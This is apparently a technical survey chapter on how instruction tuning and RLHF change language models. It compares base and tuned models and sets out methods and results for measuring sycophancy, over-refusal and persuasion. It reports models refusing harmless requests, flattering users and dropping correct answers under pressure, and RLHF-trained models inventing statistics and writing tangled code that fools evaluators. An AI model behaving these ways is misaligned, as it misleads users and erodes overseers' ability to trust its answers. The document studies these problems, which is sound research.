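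None of these measures would detect words that a model overuses. Each answer can have a varied vocabulary while thousands of answers share the same few expressions, as Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised summaries did. To find overused words, a developer has to count them across many answers and compare their frequency with that in texts on the same subjects by people or the base model. Such counts can reveal a lot. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), a program that looked only at words and short word sequences was good at distinguishing German texts written by people from those written by AI models.

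More basic kinds of fluency seem to come from pretraining. Chang and colleagues tracked duplicated steps, repeated phrases and wrong numbers of steps in the instructions that Olmo models wrote during training. These faults became rare early in pretraining, especially in the larger models, while correctness kept improving. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, tuning reduced the share of repeated phrases only from 9.7% to 9.1%.

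### Base and tuned versions of current models

To compare base and tuned models fairly, Chang and colleagues gave both kinds three worked examples and a required number of steps. The table shows the percentage of how-to requests the models answered without a serious mistake.

| Model | Base (%) | Tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2, 1B | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Olmo 2, 7B | 22.3 | 27.4 |
| Olmo 2, 32B | 35.5 | 40.6 |
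| Olmo 3, 7B | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 38.3 | 43.2 |

The gains of about 5 points are well outside the margin of error for 7,000 requests, but the small loss at 1 billion parameters is within it. Length may explain part of the gains. The tuned 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 wrote about 6% more than its base version, and its longer answers passed more often. The extra words could account for up to 2 of its 5 points, by a rough calculation from that relationship.

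These gains are modest beside InstructGPT's 85% win rate, partly because the worked examples had already shown the base models what to do. Base models have also changed, and some have already had part of the training that GPT-3 lacked. Olmo 3's developers put instruction data into the last part of pretraining, and the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 31.0% to 38.3% at that stage.

The three stages of tuning improved different things. These are the scores of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model:

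| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-corrected win rate | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| IFEval (explicit constraints) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench (unseen constraints) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

DPO raised the model's win rate with judges more than any other stage. Reinforcement learning then improved the final model's mathematics but lowered its win rate by 10 points. Models, not people, made the comparisons used for DPO, so these figures are evidence more about preference training in general than about human feedback.

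Some of the advantage of instruction tuning fades with further training. *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) put base and tuned versions of three models through the same further training. The tuned versions learned faster at first but finished only about 2% ahead on average.

### Abilities that tuning can weaken

The effect of tuning depends largely on the ability being tested. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested Qwen3 models on small grammatical choices. Base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", which depends on the next word. Tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on a sum. The researchers suggest that the first task resembles pretraining text, while the second draws on the mathematics that developers emphasise in tuning. *Epidemiology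 of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) asked models about statistics for the US population, such as how common diabetes is in different groups. Tuning improved some models' answers and worsened others'.

Tuning can also change whether a model uses knowledge it has, while leaving that knowledge in place. Laubrock tested how well six open base models and their tuned versions could tell whether a person or an AI model had written a German text. Simple classifiers that he trained on the models' internal states distinguished the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers did not, and tuning made them worse on average. It lowered their sensitivity, the distance between the two kinds of text in the evidence behind the answers, by 0.34 standard deviations. After a drop of that size, a model that started at chance would rate an AI text as more AI-like than a human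 one only about 40% of the time.

Tuning had the opposite effect on true and false statements containing "not". Every model's internal states separated true from false almost perfectly, but several base models answered badly, and tuning corrected their answers. The training data can determine whether tuning helps or hurts. When Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a tuning set, the model became better at telling human from AI writing in newspaper and textbook passages, but tended to confuse the two in chat messages.

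### The study in which base models won

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, report some of the largest apparent losses. They gave 16 base and tuned models school mathematics problems from GSM8K and medical calculations from MedCalc, such as risk scores and drug dosages. They scored each model by *pass@20*, the share of problems it got right at least once in 20 attempts. The table gives results for four of the larger models, with the base version first in each pair.

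| Model | GSM8K, no examples (%) | GSM8K, eight examples (%) | MedCalc, no examples (%) | MedCalc, one example (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 / 67.0 | 96.2 / 97.4 | 70.1 / 60.2 | 79.1 / 76.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 / 58.2 | 95.4 / 91.5 | 51.7 / 44.9 | 61.6 / 42.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 / 69.9 | 97.1 / 95.8 | 63.0 / 65.8 | 79.0 / 74.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 / 67.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 | 76.2 / 70.1 | 89.4 / 74.8 |

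Pass@20 rewards variety. If each attempt at a problem is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰. A model with a 20% chance on every problem therefore gets 20% right on a single attempt, but its pass@20 is 98.8%. A second model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both measures. Most users would be better off with the second model, because they see one answer and may not know which of 20 is right. Variety raises pass@20 even more when the answer is a small whole number, as many medical scores are, because 20 varied guesses can easily include it. This may be how the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, a tiny model, reached 93% on MedCalc's diagnosis questions.

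The trial also gave the base models' attempts much more variety. Munjal and colleagues made each base model start each of its 20 attempts with a different token. They sampled the tuned models at a temperature of 0.05, where a model picks its most likely token almost every time. For example, a model choosing between two tokens with probabilities of 60% and 40% would pick the first 99.97% of the time at that temperature. The tuned models' 20 attempts were therefore often nearly identical. Munjal and colleagues leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

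The tuned models also had to put their reasoning and answer into a structured data format, while a small helper model extracted the base models' answers from free text. The tuned Qwen3-8B solved only 67.9% of GSM8K problems without examples in this trial, even with 20 attempts. Chang and colleagues measured 95.7% for the same model on the same test. Because the loss disappears under another set-up, or after eight examples, it is unlikely to be a loss of mathematical ability. On a harder mathematics test, the base Qwen3-14B's lead also depended on the marking program, at 10.8 points with one and 0.8 with another.

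The MedCalc results are harder to dismiss, because the base models kept their lead in most cases even when both versions had an example. But some of the figures look wrong. The base models SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories, and the base Qwen3-0.6B with one example has the same scores in every category as the base Qwen3-8B without examples. These matches suggest that someone copied results into the wrong rows. The study shows that large base models can often find the right answer somewhere among varied attempts and that a tuned model's score can depend heavily on the prompt, but it does not show that tuning made the models worse at medical calculation.

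Preference training does not always lower a model's score when the model is allowed several attempts at a problem. Ettinger and colleagues found that the DPO version of their reasoning model gave less varied output than the SFT version but solved more competition problems when allowed up to 32 attempts.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model trained to decline dangerous requests may also decline harmless ones that resemble them, such as how to kill a process on a computer. A needless refusal gives the user no help at all. In Hosking and colleagues' 2023 experiment, models sometimes refused harmless tasks such as writing a product description. Chang and colleagues found that newer models still occasionally refused how-to requests taken from ordinary web pages, and the refusals came mainly from the most advanced models.

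Blind comparisons are a poor way to detect whether a model refuses harmless requests. Suppose a model would win half its comparisons, but it refuses 2% of harmless requests and loses each of those comparisons. Its win rate falls from 50% to 49%, a drop much smaller than the 4.4-point margin of error on 500 comparisons. A service with that refusal rate that receives a million harmless requests a day would refuse 20,000 of them.

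A better test uses harmless requests that contain alarming words or touch on sensitive subjects, and counts how many the model refuses. Developers need to run it alongside a test with harmful requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. The count should include partial refusals, in which the model replies but leaves out the information the user asked for.

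## Testing whether the model gives way to the user

Blind comparisons are also poor at detecting *sycophancy*, in which a model agrees with the user or gives way to them when the facts do not justify it. If the judges like agreement, a sycophantic model may win more often. Developers therefore test for sycophancy using questions with known answers that the user gets wrong.

A user may make a mistaken claim in the request, such as "I think the answer is B", or object to a correct answer the model has already given. A model can answer correctly despite a mistaken claim in the request and still drop its answer as soon as the user objects, so the two cases need separate tests.

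### A test for each behaviour

A tester can measure agreement with a claim by asking each question twice, once on its own and once with a claim that a wrong answer is correct. The tester counts only the questions the model gets right without the claim. If the model gets 700 out of 1,000 right and switches to the claimed answer on 140 of those, its flip rate is 20%. The warmth experiment used a test of this kind, in which users stated a false belief.

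Some flips happen just because the sentence mentions an option, so the tester should include a version that mentions the option without endorsing it, such as "One of the listed options is B." The wording of the claim also affects how often models flip. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested 13 kinds of social pressure on 56 open models. A wrong answer attributed to an expert flipped 55% of correct answers, and one attributed to a random person flipped 46%. When users gave the wrong answer as their own belief, the rate rose from 17% if they sounded very unsure to 47% if they sounded very sure. Describing the user as a professor or a child, without endorsing an answer, flipped less than 1%.

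To measure how often a model gives way, the tester lets it answer a question, replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and then asks for a final answer. The score is the share of correct answers that the model drops. Replacing the objection with a neutral reply, such as "Please give your final answer", shows how many it would have changed anyway. The tester should also object to wrong answers, because a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score on the correct ones but be no help to a user who had spotted a mistake.

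In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran both kinds of test on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2 and the smallest for GPT-4. When the user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Such an admission does not always lead to a wrong final answer, so the researchers counted changed answers separately.

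Sycophancy also appeared in tests of longer answers. The assistants praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it. When the user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error in their analysis, even though they could name the right poet if asked.

### What judges and reward models prefer

Sharma and colleagues then looked for a cause in the training data. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and used the features to predict which answer labellers preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, though labellers also tended to prefer truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

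A second experiment tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. The model scored an answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. That figure probably overstates its bias toward agreement, because the agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 drafts and the brief corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher. Even then, it scored the agreeing answer higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

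Crowd workers also tended to prefer corrections that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, though they had no stake in the misconceptions.

More recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is weak on average and often justified. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human comparisons. In Anthropic's collection, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 points. The margin was 8.6 points for votes on Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to capture diverse values. Many of the users' claims were true, so agreeing with them was correct.

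Some cases are more worrying than the averages. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. The two groups saw different conversations and had different instructions, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

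A slight preference among judges can have a large effect on the tuned model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the size of this effect from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective. Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. The paper uses β for the strength of optimisation, which is the inverse of the penalty weight. With β as the penalty weight, the result is:

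agreement after tuning − agreement before = Cov(A, e^(r/β)) / Z

The covariance and Z, the average of e^(r/β), are both calculated over the reference model's answers to the request. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with e^(r/β) among those answers. Under light optimisation, this means that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

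Suppose judges choose an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects them 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With β = 0.1, tuning multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. If the reference model agrees in 20% of its answers, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.86, and the tuned model agrees in about 65%. The table shows the same calculation for other starting rates of agreement and values of β.

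| Agreement before tuning | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.1 | After, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 7% | 36% |
| 20% | 23% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 55% | 88% | 98% |

A model that rarely agrees with false beliefs to begin with is better protected, though not against very strong optimisation.

The strength of the judges' preferences matters as well as their direction. Suppose judges choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds of choosing agreement is −0.28, so light optimisation makes agreement less common, even though agreement narrowly wins most pairs. Under stronger optimisation, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can reverse this result.

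Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or an objection, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score for about 30% to 40% of the questions.

They then used best-of-N, with a different model writing the answers. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on questions where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. This is good evidence for the predicted direction, and it suggests why Sharma and colleagues had found mixed effects. In that earlier work, best-of-N with Claude 2's reward model made answers less likely to agree with users' suggestions and repeat their mistakes, while reinforcement learning increased biased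 feedback and repeated mistakes.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a request also judges the answers, because that person may believe any misconception the request contains. They have not tested this.

### A penalty for agreement

Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing answers and m₀ the average over its corrections. The smallest penalty that prevents tuning from increasing agreement is:

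λ = β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

In the example, λ equals the reward gap of 0.20, and agreement returns to 20%. Shapira and colleagues prove that the model with this penalty is closer to the normally tuned model than any other model that is no more sycophantic than the reference model. But the penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so any sycophancy learned before preference optimisation remains.

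The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, and the researchers did not train a model with the penalty. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Detecting agreement with a *false* belief is likely to be the hardest part. A detector that flags all agreement would discourage the model from confirming what users get right, and optimisation can exploit a detector's errors just as it exploits a reward model's.

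The instructions given to AI judges can also reward agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on the 20 sets of criteria wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of cases on average, compared with 36.9% when the criteria emphasised the opposite values. The effect is modest, even though the researchers had chosen values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, it went in both directions.

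### Separating influence from firmness

A model can flip less often because it gives the user's claim less weight, or because it was surer of its answer to begin with. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separate the two with a pair of measures:

gap = ln P(model's own answer) − ln P(suggested answer)
push = gap without the suggestion − gap with the suggestion

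The gap is how strongly the model favours its own answer over the suggested one before the user makes the suggestion. The push is how much the suggestion reduces that gap. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

Suppose one model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.50 and the suggested wrong answer 0.30, a gap of 0.51 in natural log probability. A second model gives them 0.96 and 0.02, a gap of 3.87. If the user's claim shifts both gaps by 1.5 towards the wrong answer, the first model switches to it, while the second still favours the correct answer by 2.37. Their flip rates would differ even though the claim influenced both models equally.

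Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from five model lines (OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral). Each line has a base model, which Tülu 3 shares with Llama 3.1, and at least one tuned version. OLMo-2 and Tülu 3 also have separate SFT and DPO checkpoints. The researchers used four sets of multiple-choice questions and 40 sentences that named an option, varying who the speaker was, how reliable the speaker was and how strongly the option was stated. They read the probabilities of the answer letters directly from the model. To compare models fairly, they sorted each model's correct answers into five groups by the size of the gap.

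Base models already deferred to claims made in the request. They gave some speakers more weight than others, and tuning mostly kept that order. A professor's statement shifted the models' answers more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", and a user who insisted shifted them more than one who hedged. Across ten such comparisons, the base models and their final tuned versions matched on which statement had more influence in 196 of 200 cases.

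Much of the shift toward a suggested option had nothing to do with trust. Merely mentioning an option produced between half and all of the shift that a professor's endorsement did. In base models, attributing the opinion to a professor or the user added about one unit of log-odds to the effect of a mention. In the final versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it added two to four units, while Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 stayed close to their base model.

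Tuning also increased the typical lead of a model's preferred answer over the alternatives by a factor of two to twenty, while accuracy usually changed by only a few points. Tuned models therefore tended to change their answers less often than their base models when the request contained a claim, even though the claim influenced them no less. The larger lead also makes a model less likely to abandon a wrong answer when the user is right.

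**Objections after an answer.** Tuning made the models more likely to abandon correct answers when the user objected. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models dropped at most about 20% of correct answers in nearly every group, and almost none of their firmest. The final tuned models dropped more than half of their least firm answers, and between 6% and 52% of their firmest.

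The change was already present after SFT, so preference optimisation cannot be its only cause. In Tülu 3, the SFT checkpoint gave way most often and DPO reduced the problem, whereas in OLMo-2 the problem grew at every stage.

Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", tuned models switched to the named wrong option on 61% to 100% of questions, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question. OLMo-2's tuned versions gave up all of their firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would give up a firm answer less readily than a doubtful one. Qwen2.5's tuned version behaved that way, switching on only about a quarter of its firmest answers, so tuning does not necessarily make firm answers as easy to change as doubtful ones.

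The evidence about conversation is more limited than the evidence about claims. OLMo-2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, which left only three base models to compare. One of them, Llama 3.1, switched to the named alternative about half the time regardless of how firm its answer was, so tuning did not create all of the compliance. The main experiments used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, though firmness and push showed similar patterns in models of up to 72 billion. The tests measured only a single answer letter, so they provide little evidence about models that reason first or explain themselves at length.

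### Why other studies find different origins

Three other studies from 2026, which place the origin of sycophancy at different stages, tested for it in different ways. De Marez and colleagues compared 23 pairs of base and tuned models by including a claim in the request. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also added cues to the request, but they used seven kinds, including irrelevant arguments, worked examples with wrong answers and a fake earlier answer from the model. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a user object to the model's correct answers in 11 ways.

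| Study | Pressure | Models | Flips before | Flips after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Marez and colleagues | Claim in the request | 23 pairs | 23.3% (base) | 16.3% (fully tuned) |
| Gupta and colleagues | Claims and other cues in the request | OLMo-2, 7B | 5.3% (base) | 57.7% (SFT) |
| Blank and colleagues | Objection to an answer | OLMo-3, 7B | 12% (SFT) | 32% (DPO) |

The fall that De Marez and colleagues found fits Yao and colleagues' account. Tuning greatly increased the margin by which the models favoured the true answer. Once the researchers adjusted for each model's typical margin, they detected no difference in how far pressure moved base and tuned models. Model size also matters. The tuned version was more robust in 17 of the 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer.

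De Marez and colleagues warn that reducing a model's overconfidence could also make it easier to sway, though they did not test this.

Blank and colleagues' result depends on which models generated the preference data. For nearly half of OLMo-3's preference pairs, Qwen3-32B generated the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B generated the rejected one. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to drop a correct answer when a user objected. Training on these pairs alone raised the rate at which OLMo-3 did this to 35%, and the rate fell to 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

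The training pairs looked harmless. Only 11 of about 260,000 involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not help. The likely explanation is that DPO learns whatever distinguishes the model that wrote the preferred answers from the one that wrote the rejected answers, including habits barely visible in the answers. In 15 further training runs, the ratio of the two writing models' sycophancy rates predicted the trained model's rate well. But the larger writing models were often more sycophantic, so the experiment does not fully separate sycophancy from other differences between strong and weak models.

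This differs from the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, since nothing in the labels visibly rewarded agreement. It also explains why DPO can make a model give way either more or less often. Tülu 3's preference pairs came from a large pool of models, and its official DPO checkpoint gave way slightly less often than its SFT checkpoint, as Yao and colleagues also found. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in those pairs with ones from the two Qwen models, DPO more than doubled the rate at which the model gave way.

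The results of Gupta and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the rest. In four of their five families, the base model made less than 5% as many flips as the tuned version. These counts exaggerate the contrast, because a model that gets fewer questions right has fewer correct answers to change, but the rates for OLMo-2 still show a large increase. The different cues explain some of the discrepancy. Inside the base models, the researchers found a clear trace of the user's suggestion and almost none of the other cues, which is consistent with an early sensitivity to claims.

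The base version of Llama 3.1 flipped only 11 times across all the cues, including suggestions, whereas Yao and colleagues found that base models generally flipped more than tuned ones. Prompt format does not seem to explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues gave base models exactly the same prompts as tuned models, but Yao and colleagues tried both formats and found that the choice neither created nor removed the behaviour. Qwen2.5 is also an exception within Gupta and colleagues' study, because its base model flipped more often than its tuned version. For now, the safest conclusion is that tuning often makes models give way to objections, and that its effect on how they respond to claims in a request depends on the model, the cue and the measure.

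### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

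The update combined several changes, including the extra reward based on users' ratings and new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment, which Willison quotes, was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports that OpenAI said the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

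An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the old reward scores a correction 0.3 higher than an agreeing answer, and the new reward scores the agreeing answer 0.5 higher. Their average then scores the agreeing answer 0.1 higher, so optimisation that used to suppress agreement would increase it. OpenAI's account does not establish how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news report on the episode, says that testers concentrated on tone and style and had no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some felt the model was slightly "off", but it did well in A/B tests, which compare two versions on real users, and OpenAI went ahead. Those tests relied on the same kind of immediate approval as the new reward, so they were unlikely to reveal its faults. In its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,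 OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Rates for recent models

Some of the most recent rates come from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who wrote 3,298 messages in which an invented user makes a doubtful or false claim. They sent these to 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An AI judge, which matched human verdicts about 92% of the time, marked whether each model agreed when it should have challenged the claim. Rates of wrongly agreeing ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with several Claude models near the bottom. Some of the models tested were older, such as GPT-4o Mini, so the highest rates are weak evidence about the newest ones.

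Across the 14 models, the average rate rose from 14.0% when the user seemed open to disagreement to 34.2% when they did not, as with a patient who insists on a particular drug. The messages were designed to provoke agreement, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower.

Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate by a further 7 points on average. The increase was only 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus but 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. When a long conversation separated the profile from the message, the rate was still 2 to 4 points above normal. If an assistant stores information about its users, its developer should therefore run the tests with that information included.

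These figures measure agreement with a claim in a single message, so a low score does not show that a model will keep its answer when the user objects. In the studies that Yao and colleagues review, models dropped a correct answer after an objection on 10% to 80% of questions, depending on the model and the wording of the objection. Most of these results come from older chat models.

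## Testing how persuasive the model has become

Tuning could make a model good at persuading users to agree with it, the opposite problem to sycophancy, in which the model gives in to the user. Labellers choose the answers they find convincing, and their preference for confident wording shows that an answer can convince them without being right.

Persuasion can mean convincing a judge that an answer to a factual question is correct, or changing a person's opinion on something like public policy. The two need separate tests, because a model that can convince a judge of a wrong answer may not be able to change anyone's vote.

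### How to measure each kind

For factual questions, the most useful measure is the *false positive rate*, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept as correct. Overall approval is ambiguous because it can rise when the model becomes more accurate or when evaluators accept more of its wrong answers. Suppose a model gets half its questions right, and evaluators accept 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so they approve 60% of all its answers. Approval rises to 70% if the model starts getting three-quarters of the questions right, but also if its accuracy stays the same and evaluators start accepting 60% of its wrong answers.

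To measure a change of opinion, researchers ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, let them talk with a model that argues for it, and ask again. Ratings can drift without any persuasion, so a control group skips the conversation or chats about something unrelated. The effect is:

average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

If both groups start at 45 and finish at 56 and 46, the effect is 10 points. This is an average difference on the scale, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed sides.

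These experiments need many participants because differences between tuning methods are often only a point or two. With n people in each group and a standard deviation of s in their final ratings, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two groups is roughly 1.96 × s × √(2/n). If s is 20 points, 500 people per group give a margin of 2.5 points, and a margin of 1 point requires about 3,100 per group.

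### Wrong answers that look right

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. In a reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. In a programming task, a DeepSeek model wrote solutions to problems with an average of 34 tests each. Both models went through SFT and then PPO.

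The researchers ran the reading task with two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs in a similar way, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests for each.

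Another 35 people then judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' errors, before → after (%) | Wrong answers accepted, before → after (%) |
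|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

After RLHF, evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points in reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 in programming, although the models hardly became more accurate. In the reading case, evaluators ended up making more errors than if they had guessed at random.

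Carelessness does not seem to be the reason. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it.

The tuned reading model was better at inventing evidence. It supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. The tuned programming model wrote more tangled code. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clearer layout made the mistake easy to find.

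In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. Accuracy improved, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, and that reinforcement learning does not inevitably make errors more convincing.

### The dispute over the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code for the reading experiment and found that the reward models never received the passage during reinforcement learning, which the original paper did not mention. The reward models could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but they could not check it against the passage.

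The language model saw very little of the passage either, because the code cut it to 482 tokens. The critics asked GPT-4o whether the shortened texts contained enough information to answer the question. According to a longer version of the critique, 88.6% of the training texts and 86.4% of the validation texts did not. GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly given the full text, so its judgement is reasonably trustworthy here. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter for about 98% of questions. It could still learn to sound convincing, even though in most cases it had no way to learn to answer correctly.

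The critics then fixed the version of the experiment that used the general reward. They gave both models the full text, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 could not take inputs that long. They also had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% before RLHF to 72% after it, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%.

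The cut texts explain only part of the result. When Chandna and colleagues cut the texts again but kept their other changes, the model learned little, yet the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The newer model or the new instructions must also have mattered. The researchers had limited computing power and did not test these changes separately.

They also did not repeat the human study, rerun the version with the task-specific reward, or run a repaired version of the programming experiment, so nobody knows how convincing the repaired model's remaining errors are. Suppose evaluators accepted 70.2% of them, as they did in the original study, up from 46.7% before RLHF. Accepted errors would still fall from about 24% of all answers to 20% because the model would make fewer errors, but each error would be harder to catch.

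The programming experiment had milder faults. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense code. The critics say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the result.

Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply included in the longer version of the critique. They point out that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same problem. They say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

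That defence is only partly convincing. A person in a hurry can still look up a quotation, and the evaluators in this study had the passage, while the reward model did not. The original paper also described its methods as standard practice. Its reading results are good evidence that a reward model without access to the facts can teach a language model to argue well for wrong answers, but weak evidence about how much this happens in a properly built RLHF system. The programming result has held up better, although its reward came from two easy tests instead of human comparisons.

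The critics do not doubt the general danger, which Carroll had also studied in the booking experiment with simulated users.

### Changing political opinions

The largest study of opinion change is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, 2025). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models on 76,977 people in the UK, using 707 political issues. They told each model which position to argue for, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

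Talking with GPT-4o moved people's opinions 2.9 points (41%) further than reading a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

To find out how much model size matters, the researchers gave a range of open models the same SFT on 100,000 ordinary conversations. In these models, ten times as much pretraining compute added about 1.8 points of persuasion. Commercial models did not reliably become more persuasive with scale, probably because each company tunes its models differently.

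The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. The researchers believe that the two versions are the same size and differ only in post-training. In a direct comparison, the later version moved opinions by 3.5 points more, a larger gain than they would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute.

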